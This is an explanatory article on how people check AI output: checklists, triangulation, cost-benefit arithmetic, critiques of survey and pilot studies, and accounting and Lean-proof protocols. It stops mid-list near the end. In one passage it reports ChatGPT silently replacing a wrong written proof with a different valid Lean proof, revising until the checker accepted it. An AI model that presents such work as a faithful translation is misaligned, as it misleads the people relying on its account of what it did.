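# Verification scaffolds for AI-assisted work: checklists, triangulation and iterative refinement

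## What it means to check AI output, and how to measure a check

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write summaries, reports, code and calculations, and some of what they write is wrong. The mistakes are often hard to see because a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. Anyone who relies on the output has to check it, often by reading it through and stopping at whatever looks odd. A verification scaffold is a structure, sometimes as small as five questions on a card, that makes checking an explicit step in the task, with stated criteria.

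Suppose a manager gives a chatbot a 40-page office lease and asks for a one-page summary, wanting to know whether the firm can move out next year. The summary gives a notice period of three months, but an amendment at the back of the lease sets it at six.

To catch this, the manager first has to know what would be good enough. For this decision, the summary must give the correct notice period, end date and any penalty for leaving early, and it must not omit a clause that changes them. An error about the parking spaces would not matter. Conditions like these are called adequacy criteria when someone sets them before looking at the output.

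The manager next needs to find the evidence, here the clause and its amendment, which can be slow. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 researchers think aloud while they used language models to look for research information. Answers that did not make their sources clear, or did not match them, hindered the researchers. The manager at least has the lease to hand and, with the clause open, must decide whether to accept the summary, reject it or use only part of it. If the manager rejects the summary, they send it back with a specific complaint and then check the new version, since a rewrite can correct the notice period but omit the penalty.

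### Three kinds of scaffold, and some things that are not scaffolds

A checklist lists the adequacy criteria for the person to check one at a time. Triangulation compares the result with two or more sources or methods that are unlikely to share the same mistake. For example, the manager might read the amendment and also ask the landlord's agent for the last date to give notice. Asking the same chatbot twice is a poor substitute because the second answer may well repeat the first one's mistake. Such shared mistakes, called correlated errors, make agreement between two checkers weaker evidence that the result is correct. Iterative refinement is a planned series of rounds in which a person or another model criticises the draft and the writer or the model then revises it. The term "verification scaffolds" for these structures was proposed in a study at Deggendorf, Germany. A team can use all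 three on one document.

General training in AI use differs from a verification scaffold, which builds a check into the task itself. In spring 2026 an engineering mechanics instructor at Boston University gave one section of the course nine demonstrations of language models, each 10 to 15 minutes long, on topics such as which programming tasks to delegate and how to test a model on course problems. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* that of 60 students who attended at least one, 25 said the demonstrations had changed how they used AI at least somewhat and 21 said not at all. The demonstrations did not add a step to the students' homework that made them stop and check an answer.

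A warning label appears at the right moment but leaves all the checking to the reader. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes another Boston University experiment, in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries checked them significantly more often. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and students still did little checking of it; some said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. Labels are also subject to habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt that they see often and that rarely matters.

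People seem to want more from a notice than a warning that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked survey respondents to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Respondents generally found reminders to check the results helpful and statements that AI makes mistakes unhelpful. Some wanted to know exactly how to double-check, which a checklist can tell them.

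A fully automatic test, such as a script that recomputes the totals in a spreadsheet, does not require anyone to judge the result. Where such a test exists, it usually takes less work than a human check, and a scaffold can include it as one item. But a script that checks whether the lease summary contains a notice period will not detect that an amendment has replaced that period, unless someone has worked out how to test for that too.

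### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a firm has 100 lease summaries and 10 of them are wrong. Its check has a catch rate of 60%, meaning that it detects 60% of the wrong summaries, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. On average the results look like this:

| | Accepted | Sent back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong summaries | 4 | 6 |
| 90 correct summaries | 85.5 | 4.5 |

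The four wrong summaries the firm accepts are cases of overreliance (accepting a wrong AI output), and the 4.5 correct ones it sends back are cases of underreliance (rejecting a correct output). The check reduces the share of accepted summaries with an error from 10% to about 4.5%. More than two in five of the summaries the firm sends back are correct.

Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, or avoid every false alarm by accepting everything. Real designs can also improve one rate while worsening the other, in less obvious ways. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Reporting only the drop in overreliance would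 have made the design look better than it was.

### When a check is worth its cost

Every check adds friction: time, effort or interruption. Whether the friction is worth it depends on how often the output is wrong and how much a missed error costs. A check pays when

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R**

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents per output, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the extra share of errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from each error that gets through. The right side is what the firm pays for the check, where c is the cost of one check, f is the false-alarm rate, and R is the cost of the rework that a false alarm causes.

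If each check of the 100 summaries takes 4 minutes and each false alarm wastes 20, the firm spends 400 minutes on checking and 90 on the 4.5 false alarms, or 490 minutes in all. If nobody would otherwise have noticed any of the errors, d is 0.6 and the firm catches six errors in that time. The check is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than losing about 82 minutes. Giving notice on an office lease three months late will do far more harm than that, but a muddled sentence about parking will do less.

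The firm has to correct a wrong summary no matter when it finds the mistake, so L includes only the additional harm from finding it late.

The term d is the increase in the catch rate due to the scaffold, and it is easily confused with the whole catch rate. Suppose the manager would have caught 40% of the errors by ordinary reading, and the checklist raises this to 60%. Then d is only 0.2, and with the other figures unchanged, the loss from a missed error must exceed about 245 minutes, or four hours. To estimate d, a trial needs a comparison group working without the scaffold. It also needs one to estimate f if people would have rejected some correct outputs anyway.

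Better models also raise the threshold. If only 1% of the summaries are wrong and everything else matches the first example, a missed error must waste about 832 minutes, nearly 14 hours, before a four-minute check of every summary is worthwhile. That is a reason to save slow checks for work where a mistake would do serious damage and to look for quicker checks, rather than to stop checking leases.

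### What people say they do now

Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 people in the United States between 8 and 14 May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, region and income. One open-ended question asked whether respondents check results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. The researchers excluded 61 of the 951 answers as irrelevant.

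Of the remaining 890, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 28% who gave a general yes and 13% who said they always check. Another 24% said they check rarely or not at all. The 669 people who reported checking make up 45% of the whole sample, which includes the 37% who did not use generative AI.

25% of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources, mostly search engines and websites. A few asked a second AI tool, and some asked human experts. People who did not check tended to say that the task was unimportant or that they trusted the system. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

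About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this trigger fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot, such as a plausible but incorrect notice period of three months.

Other surveys give very different totals. In a YouGov survey from the same month, Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly how often they took each of seven listed steps, from looking things up online to talking to a friend. Of these, 94.7% verified some of the time, 39 people never did, and 14 always did. The list probably reminded people of steps they had taken only once or twice, and the sample left out anyone who rarely uses AI. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that 84.6% of its respondents cross-checked against external sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*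 (2025) cites lower figures from an EY survey, in which fewer than one in three users verify AI content, and from a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees rely on output without checking it. These surveys covered different groups and used different definitions of checking, so we would not read any one of them as the rate at which people check.

In an engineering mechanics study at Boston University, Geng and colleagues asked students what, if anything, they do "to check whether an AI-generated response is correct", near the start of the semester and at the end. They sorted the answers into five categories, and a student could appear in several.

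| Category | What students described | Start (100 students) | End (99 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Solving the problem themselves to test the AI's answer | 25% | 30% |
| | Reading through the AI's steps for errors | 34% | 26% |
| | Judging whether the result is plausible, for instance its units or size | 13% | 5% |
| External cross-reference | Course materials and answer keys | 13% | 16% |
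| | Online search | 8% | 14% |
| | Classmates | 11% | 8% |
| | Another AI model, or a fresh run of the same one | 10% | 9% |
| Strategies within the conversation | Follow-up questions meant to expose errors | 2% | 6% |
| | Asking the AI to re-check its work | 0% | 3% |
| Limited or no verification | Checking only rarely, or when something seems off | 5% | 12% |
| | No checking | 2% | 1% |
| Not applicable | Does not use AI | 3% | 3% |

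The table leaves out a few smaller groups and the answers that fit no category. Three AI models sorted the answers, and a fourth settled their disagreements. There is no human-coded sample to check the sorting against, so differences of a few points deserve little weight.

The categories are still useful because the methods in them probably differ in strength. A student who solves the problem alone produces a second result that the AI has not influenced, while one who reads through the AI's steps may accept its mistakes. When the AI re-checks its own answer, errors in the check are correlated with errors in the answer.

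### Why self-reports cannot give a catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many outputs were wrong, including those that nobody noticed. Survey respondents can't supply that number. In the YouGov survey, 19% said they had received no false or inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the past 30 days, but their replies don't show whether each of them received only correct answers or missed every mistake. Respondents' confidence doesn't settle this either, since 95.4% of the same sample felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of AI answers.

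People may also check less than they say. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even on the system where students engaged most, they clicked on only about 12% of the references, while their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary in Google's results very rarely followed its sources; The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives the figure as 1%. The student sample was very small, many Google searches concern things that nobody would bother to verify, and people can check without clicking a link. Still, this recorded behaviour seems at odds with surveys in which three-quarters or more of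 respondents say they check.

Counting how often people open sources doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because a person can open the right source and miss the discrepancy. Satisfaction ratings are even weaker evidence. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) notes that favourable ratings alone cannot establish whether people recognised an incorrect result.

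Researchers can measure a check directly by giving people AI outputs with known errors. Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) have designed such an experiment in *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, using a literature review task. The AI's output contains fabricated citations and misleading conclusions, and system logs record what participants verify. To estimate every term in the break-even rule, a study like this also needs correct outputs, to count false alarms, and a group that works without the scaffold. It needs many errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If people catch 6 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 of 100, it narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

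## The Deggendorf study and its proposal for checklists and cross-checks

Researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, who proposed the term verification scaffold, gave people four mathematics problems and let them use ChatGPT if they wished. They did not plant errors in the AI output, but compared people's confidence with the number of answers they got right. They concluded that people using AI now find it harder to check a solution than to produce one, and proposed checklists and cross-checks as a remedy. The data support much less than that, but the proposal is still worth working through because it is specific enough to try on a real problem.

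Two papers contain most of the material. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, report the third and last wave of the study and describe the scaffolds in the most detail. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, combine all three waves and add a broader framework called ACTIVE. (The lead author is the same person, under two spellings.)

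### Three waves and four problems

The waves ran between 29 January and 9 July 2025, a little over five months, though the 2026 paper gives the length as six. The first wave had 21 participants, the second 36 and the third 23. Most were students or staff at one campus, and the researchers recruited them through mailing lists, classes and lab activities. By the third wave, 22 of the 23 participants used AI every day.

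In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025) set out a plan that allowed people to skip a wave or join late, so the study did not follow one fixed group. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third, and the share of women went from 48% to 33% to 61%. Changes in the results between waves may therefore reflect who answered rather than any change in individual respondents.

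Participants filled in the same online questionnaire each time, which took about 10 to 15 minutes. It included four problems, so anyone who came back had seen them before. Problem 1 is to calculate 20% of 150. Problem 2 is to find the right angle in a triangle using Pythagoras' theorem. Problem 3 is a probability question with two draws, in which the first draw changes the odds for the second. Problem 4 is to find the most profitable plan for a firm that makes two products under several limits.

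For each problem, participants rated its difficulty, said whether they would consult ChatGPT and gave their answer, which the researchers marked as right or wrong. Those who had used ChatGPT were also meant to say whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

The study had no control group, since nobody was assigned to work with or without ChatGPT. The researchers also ran no inferential tests, which check whether a difference is larger than chance would easily produce. They call the study a pilot and say that causal claims would need randomised trials.

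### The results of the third wave

| Problem | Asked ChatGPT | Thought the solution correct | Said they could prove it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Percentage | 4.5% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 95.2% (20 of 21) |
| 2. Triangle | 43.5% | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% (17 of 21) |
| 3. Probability | 59.1% | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% (12 of 18) |
| 4. Production plan | 63.6% | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% (11 of 23) |

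Hümmer and colleagues calculate two gaps from these columns. The belief-performance gap is the share of people who thought the solution correct minus the share who answered correctly, which was 46.0 percentage points on Problem 4. The proof-belief gap is the share who said they could prove the solution minus the share who thought it correct, which was −13.8 points on the same problem. The researchers take the belief-performance gap as a sign of severe overconfidence, and the proof-belief gap as a sign that people knew they could not verify what they believed.

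Accuracy hardly changed over the study. On Problem 4 it went from 50.0% to 46.7% to 47.8%, while the share of people who asked ChatGPT about that problem rose from 41.2% to 63.6%. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real change. The 95% confidence interval for the last accuracy figure, 11 correct answers out of 23, runs from about 27% to 69%.

### Confidence and accuracy cover different people

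According to both papers, the confidence figures describe people who used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figures describe everyone who answered. Subtracting one from the other can produce a gap even if nobody was overconfident. If most ChatGPT users got Problem 4 right and most non-users got it wrong, the users' justified confidence would look excessive next to the average accuracy of all respondents.

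The published percentages do not quite fit that description, either. Nobody in the first wave asked ChatGPT about Problem 1, yet in the published results 80% thought the solution was correct and 100% could prove it. Some people who had not used ChatGPT must have answered the confidence questions.

The third wave is small enough that its percentages can be converted back into head counts. In a group of at most 23 people, 93.8% must be 15 out of 16. On Problem 4, 14 people had asked ChatGPT, so at least two of the 16 who rated the solution had not. On Problem 2, 16 people rated the solution but only 10 had asked ChatGPT.

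The same arithmetic undermines the proof-belief gap. On Problem 2, 81.0% can only be 17 out of 21, so 17 people said they could prove the solution, while only 15 said they thought it was correct. The published gap is still −12.8 points because the two percentages have different denominators. The gap therefore cannot show that people believed answers they knew they could not prove.

Part of the belief-performance gap remains. All 23 participants answered Problem 4, and 11 got it right. If 15 people thought the solution was correct, at least four of them were wrong, assuming they submitted the solution they had rated. Among the 16 who gave a rating, between 4 and 11 could have answered correctly, so their gap is between 25 and 69 percentage points. The published gap of 46 points is within that range, but the true gap could be little more than half as large.

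### Two accuracy figures for the hardest problem

Huemmer and colleagues give the accuracy on Problem 4 as 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another. The lower figure gives a belief-performance gap of 80.8 points, which they present as a main finding in their abstract. The 2026 paper uses 47.8% and a gap of 46.0 points in its text, but its summary table still lists 13.0% and 80.8.

The 47.8% figure is much better supported than the 13.0%, which has no count behind it. The 47.8% comes with a count of 11 correct and 12 wrong answers, those counts add up to the published totals for all four problems, and the figure also appears in the discussion of people's mistakes. A gap of 80.8 points should therefore not be quoted from this study.

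The abstract of the 2026 paper gives yet another gap for the most complex problems, 34.6 points. That figure comes from the second wave, and the team had already published it in a report also called *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*. The 2026 discussion also says that ChatGPT use on Problem 4 rose from 44.4% to 63.6%, but this compares the share of first-wave participants who said they would use it with the share of third-wave participants who said they had.

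### Did nobody refine their answers?

Hümmer and colleagues report that no participant in any wave adopted iterative refinement, and they repeatedly cite this "complete absence" as evidence that people lack a structure for checking. The finding comes from a question about how people usually tackle a difficult or complex problem. Nobody chose the listed option "ChatGPT, Reformulation, ChatGPT, Reformulation".

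That option describes rewording the request and asking again, without thinking the problem through or opening another source. People who didn't choose it may still revise. The most popular option in the third wave, at 39.1%, was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then process the result further, and "further processing" could easily include revision.

Elsewhere in the paper, Huemmer and colleagues say that participants handled complex problems with "iterative validation" and "multiple AI verification cycles". The participants' answers, printed in an appendix, give this some support. One person wrote "Think Research ChatGPT Check reformulation if required ChatGPT Check", and another described checking ChatGPT's answer on Google and perhaps going back with a new question. Those are two of the 17 answers listed for complex problems, so loops that included an outside check seem to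 have been uncommon.

### What the data can support

People did worse on the harder problems, and the drop from 20 correct out of 21 to 11 out of 23 is too large to attribute to chance. The drop is little evidence about AI's effect, since people do worse on harder problems with or without it. At least a few people were confident in a wrong answer, which is a reason not to treat confidence as a check.

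People also rated their own ability to check a solution lower for harder problems. In the third wave, 86% said they could do so for simple problems, 68% for difficult ones and 59% for complex ones. The report on the first wave had already called this decline with difficulty a "verification crisis". It is much less clear whether the ability fell over time. Between the first and third waves, the share who said they could check solutions to complex problems in general fell from 65.0% to 59.1%, but the share who said they could prove the solution to Problem 4 itself rose from 66.7% to 80.0%.

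The study does not show how often participants caught ChatGPT's errors, because the papers do not report ChatGPT's answers. A wrong final answer might be an AI error that the participant accepted, the participant's own mistake, or a correct AI answer that the participant changed. The figures show only that at least three of the 12 wrong answers to Problem 4 came from people who had asked ChatGPT, since at most nine people did the problem without it.

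Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not independently assess participants' ability to verify, and suggest that future studies ask participants to find errors deliberately planted in AI solutions. Their claim of "definitive evidence" that the difficulty has moved from producing solutions to validating them goes well beyond the data. To show such a shift, they needed to measure both abilities at two points in time, and they measured neither directly.

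### The proposed scaffolds

Huemmer and colleagues propose three structures, and the 2026 paper repeats them.

- An assumption record is a written list of the premises and limits behind a question, which the user makes before consulting the AI. It is meant to stop people from accepting an answer without looking at what it rests on.
- An adequacy criteria checklist breaks the vague instruction to verify into steps suited to the field.
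- A triangulation procedure requires the user to compare the answer with several independent sources, methods or AI systems.

The 2025 paper fits the three into a workflow with seven stages. The user first breaks the problem into parts, then sets the adequacy criteria, and then plans which sources and tests to use. In the fourth stage, the user consults the AI, along with books and other sources. The user then runs the tests, records the evidence in writing, and makes the decision. The criteria come before the AI's answer so that the user can't adjust them to fit it.

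Iterative refinement happens at the last stage, when an answer that does not meet the criteria goes through another round. This is more demanding than asking the AI to improve its work, because each round has a stated reason to begin and a stated condition for ending. The Deggendorf data do not show whether rounds of criticism and revision improve a draft; the evidence on that question comes from other studies.

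The workflow also matches the effort to the difficulty of the task. A simple task needs one check and a short note. A difficult one needs two sources. A complex one needs a second method, a test of how much the answer changes when the assumptions change, attempts to prove the answer wrong, and a full record. But errors in an easy task, such as finding the notice period in a lease, can still be expensive.

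Nobody in the study used the proposed scaffolds. In the second-wave report, the researchers planned to introduce verification scaffolds, proof requirements and training in trust in the third wave. But the third-wave paper describes the same kind of survey as before and leaves experiments on the scaffolds to future research. The Deggendorf research therefore provides no estimate of how many extra errors the scaffolds catch, how many correct answers they reject or how long they take. Other researchers have tested questions about assumptions in an experiment, but as a prompt on AI output rather than as the proposed workflow.

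### The ACTIVE framework

The 2026 paper places the scaffolds inside a larger set of recommendations for schools, employers and individuals. Each letter of ACTIVE stands for one part:

- Awareness and assessment: know what the AI and the user can each do, and sort tasks accordingly.
- Critical verification protocols: check outputs by a set procedure and document the check.
- Transparent integration with human-in-the-loop: record where a person reviewed, changed or overruled the AI.
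- Iterative skill development: keep practising without AI.
- Verification confidence calibration: compare people's confidence with their actual accuracy.
- Ethical and contextual evaluation: consider whether AI suits the setting, and what relying on it does to expertise over the long run.

Only the second part is a verification scaffold in the sense used here. The others are mostly training, record-keeping and policy. Iterative skill development, despite its name, is about practice and has little to do with revising a draft.

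Hümmer and colleagues say that the framework is "not yet empirically validated" and that organisations should treat its parts as hypotheses to test locally. Their own figures already cast doubt on one suggestion, a warning when people's confidence that they can verify a solution falls below their confidence in the solution itself. On Problem 4 in the first wave, 63.6% thought the solution correct and 66.7% said they could prove it, so there would have been no warning, although half the answers were wrong. They also propose comparing confidence with marked answers, which would have revealed this overconfidence.

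### Trying the scaffolds on a small problem

Suppose a workshop has four days to fill. A day spent making tables earns €300 and a day spent making chairs earns €200, but there is only enough wood for three days of tables. Let x be the number of table days and y the number of chair days, and count the earnings in hundreds of euros. The owner asks an AI to

**maximise 3x + 2y, where x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and neither x nor y is negative.**

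Before asking, the owner writes an assumption record. Days can be split, the limits are maximums rather than targets, and the figure of three table days comes from the stock list. The owner also writes a checklist with three items:

1. Every stated limit holds.
2. The stated earnings match the plan.
3. There is a reason why no permitted plan earns more.

The AI answers that the workshop should make tables on all four days and earn 12. The arithmetic is right, since 3 × 4 is 12, and the plan fits into four days, so a reader who only redid the calculation would accept it. Checking the first item on the checklist reveals the error, because x is 4 and the limit is 3.

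The owner sends the answer back with that specific complaint. Suppose the AI now proposes two days of each, for earnings of 10. The new plan passes the first two items because every limit holds and the sum is right, but it is still not the best plan.

Many participants in Deggendorf made this kind of mistake on Problem 4, which allowed at most 100 units in total and required that product B exceed product A by no more than 20 units. A large group chose 80 units of A and 20 of B. This plan met every limit and earned 4,600, but the best plan, 100 units of A and none of B, earned 5,000. Huemmer and colleagues suggest that people treated the limit of 20 as a number to hit exactly, or simply preferred to make some of each product. A checklist that asked only about the limits would have caught none of these answers. The assumption record's line about maximums and targets might have prevented some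 of them, and the third item would have required people to look for a better plan.

For the workshop, a short proof settles the third item. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3,

which simplifies to

**3x + 2y ≤ 11.**

The left side equals what the workshop earns, so no permitted plan can earn more than 11. Three days of tables and one of chairs meets every limit and earns 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11, so it is the best plan.

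Chairs appear only in the first limit, so its multiplier must be 2 to produce 2y. That also produces 2x, and adding the second limit once supplies the missing x. The AI can propose these multipliers, and the owner can check the addition in a few seconds. Proofs like this are often much easier to check than to find, so they are worth asking an AI for. Problem 4 has an even shorter proof. Product A earns 50 a unit and B earns 30, so 100 units can never earn more than 5,000.

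To triangulate, the owner can use a different method. In a problem of this kind, with straight-line limits that close off the permitted region, at least one corner of that region gives the best result. There are four corners here:

| Table days (x) | Chair days (y) | Earnings (3x + 2y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 |

The two methods agree on 11, and a slip in the algebra of one would probably not turn up in the other. But both start from the same written limits. If the stock list is out of date and there is wood for only two days of tables, both methods will still give 11, for a plan that the workshop can't carry out. The best feasible plan would then be two days of each, for 10, which the owner has just rejected. Recalculating won't reveal the error in the stock list. With the assumption record, the owner at least knows which number to check, by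 counting the wood.

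## Three written protocols, for accounting, research and software

The two methods in the workshop example solved the problem as written, but the owner needed a plan for the real workshop. Passing any check certifies only the item checked, which may not be the claim that matters.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) describe searching Barclays' 2024 annual report for the bank's impairment allowance, the money it sets aside for expected loan losses, on UK mortgages in Stage 1, the accounting category for loans whose credit risk has not risen significantly. The allowance is £36 million, on page 308 of the file, but their search ranked page 324 first. On that page, £36 million is the total of a different adjustment, and the Stage 1 amount is £7 million. Anyone who checked only that the right number appears near the right words would have accepted the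 wrong page.

Three designs published in 2026 try to deal with this problem in accounting, research and software. All three are specific enough to follow, but nobody has measured how many errors they catch.

### Accounting: an estimate first and a signature last

The protocol by Huang and colleagues is for professionals who use a language model to help with a judgement. One of their illustrations is a going-concern assessment, in which an auditor decides whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. The file contains forecasts, debt terms, a notice that the company has defaulted, and statements from management that it will refinance. The auditor works through four stages:

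1. **Independent estimate.** The auditor records a conclusion, the evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100. The interface hides the model's output until this is done. Here the auditor would distinguish a signed refinancing commitment from management's expectation of getting one.
2. **Source-linked output.** The model gives a recommendation, with a link from each claim to its place in the file, and lists what is missing or would change the advice. It might cite the default notice as a reason for concern, and add that the file contains no confirmation of new financing.
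3. **Three questions.** Does the auditor agree with the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7? What evidence did the auditor consult that the model did not, or the reverse? Where does the auditor's reasoning diverge from the model's?
4. **Signed record.** The auditor writes and signs a final conclusion, which the system stores with everything from the earlier stages. Each disputed claim needs a stated outcome: addressed, accepted with a reason, or decision withheld.

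The first stage is a cognitive forcing function, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it could backfire if an auditor clings to a wrong first estimate. They also warn that the third-stage check could become a formality, and that a completed checklist can hide a poor review. An auditor can answer all three questions without opening a single cited page, so no one could tell from the answers alone whether the auditor had noticed a mix-up like the one at Barclays.

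### The adaptive rule

Huang and colleagues call the protocol adaptive because the division of work depends on the task, though the rule for dividing it stays the same whatever the results. The firm first splits the job into units, each with one output and one acceptance criterion. For each unit, it then decides whether someone can check the output by tracing or recalculating it under settled assumptions, or must weigh competing assumptions or evidence.

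| Type of work | Settled criteria and assumptions | Competing assumptions or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Model helps extract, person checks coverage | Person leads |
| Analysis | Model leads, person verifies | Model proposes options, person chooses and defends one |
| Judgement | Model sets out an analysis, person gives the opinion | Person leads, model argues against them |
| Communication | Model drafts, person controls the tone and signs | Person leads, model helps with format and citations |

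If a unit mixes the two columns and the firm can't split it, a person leads. Even where the table suggests that the model could lead, five conditions must hold first:

- The acceptance criteria and main assumptions are fixed.
- The necessary sources are available, with a list of the important evidence.
- That version of the model has passed a local test on this kind of work.
- Someone can check the sources and calculations independently.
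- A responsible reviewer can deal with exceptions.

If the firm does not know whether a condition holds, it counts as unmet.

The rule specifies who leads more clearly than how much checking a case gets. Huang and colleagues define four levels: a person working alone, one who sees the model's output, one who also has the three questions, and one who has all of this plus an optional round of challenges to the model. But these are groups in a planned experiment that would assign people to levels at random. The table includes suggestions for some back-and-forth in two of its eight cells, but there is otherwise no rule for matching a level to a case.

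A made-up loan record shows the split between calculation and judgement at work. The bank is owed 1,000,000, the assumed chance of default is 3%, and the assumed loss after a default is 40%, so the expected loss is

**1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000.**

Anyone can confirm that the multiplication gives 12,000. But the record contains no conclusion about whether that is the right amount to set aside as the allowance, because nobody has established which stage the loans belong in, how to discount the losses or whether the economic scenarios are adequate.

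### What Huang and colleagues tested

No accountant has used the protocol on a case. Huang and colleagues outline an experiment with four groups of 225 professionals, but they describe the numbers as hypothetical and have not recruited anyone. They have tested only parts of the design.

The search test used 18 figures from the annual reports of HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered, which total 1,406 pages. An ordinary keyword search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. Requiring the value, period and unit to appear on the page improved neither count, and the wrong Barclays page passed this check.

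They also wrote software that checks whether a record is complete and consistent. The latest version gave the intended result on 42 made-up records, including one designed to expose the software's limits. That record repeats the Barclays mix-up. The text of the claim requires a Stage 1 allowance, but both structured fields that identify the figure list it as the adjustment total. The record passes because it is complete and the two fields agree.

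Human checkers reached different results. One person had confirmed all 18 figures and their labels without a correction. When two others, who described themselves as an accountant and an audit manager, checked the same figures, 16 of their 36 responses marked at least one discrepancy or unclear point. Nobody has worked out who was right, so 16 out of 36 is not an error rate, but the responses suggest that people can disagree about whether a figure matches its source even with the page in front of them.

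The same two people also classified 20 invented cases, some deliberately awkward. They agreed on the type of work in all 20, but there were only 12 cases that both treated as a single unit belonging in one column of the table. The other eight would need splitting, more information or a person in charge.

### When a correct proof proves something else

Mathematics ought to be the easiest field in which to verify AI-assisted work, because computers can check proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows. But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the same as the one in the paper.

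Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has a two-line example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles.

Lean would at least reject any proof of that statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, one theorem says that a continuous function on a closed interval has a highest point, one at least as high as all the others. If the translation says instead that for every point there is some point at least as high, the statement is true of any function, since one can pick the same point twice, and Lean would accept the proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a general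 form of this theorem as an example and reports that current translation systems accept both the right version and the trivial one.

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By Xena's count in November, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for around 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

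Even when the Lean statement matches the written theorem, the Lean proof may use a different argument, so it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead.

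Bastounis and colleagues say this happens because the AI revises the code until Lean accepts it, with no step that checks whether the reasoning has stayed the same. They found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives where the Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but say it does not show that the written proof is.

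They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. That result covers all possible texts and shows little about how hard a typical one is to resolve. According to Xena, a Lean expert can usually tell whether a formal statement matches the informal one by reading it, but not always. The formal statement of the classification theorem for finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

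### Research: tools, an audit and four human decisions

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a procedure for handling this problem in AI-produced results in any field. It distinguishes the claim (what the author states), the artefact (the code or formal statement that a tool runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but somebody else has to check that the artefact matches the claim.

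The researcher starts by listing the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any reading that matters. This is the first of four points where a human decides. The list is then frozen so the AI can't replace a claim with an easier one.

Checking tools have to meet five criteria:

- Documentation makes clear what each result means.
- The tool has a record of validation.
- It has version numbers, so that others can repeat a run.
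- The AI agent can see the complete output, including warnings and failures.
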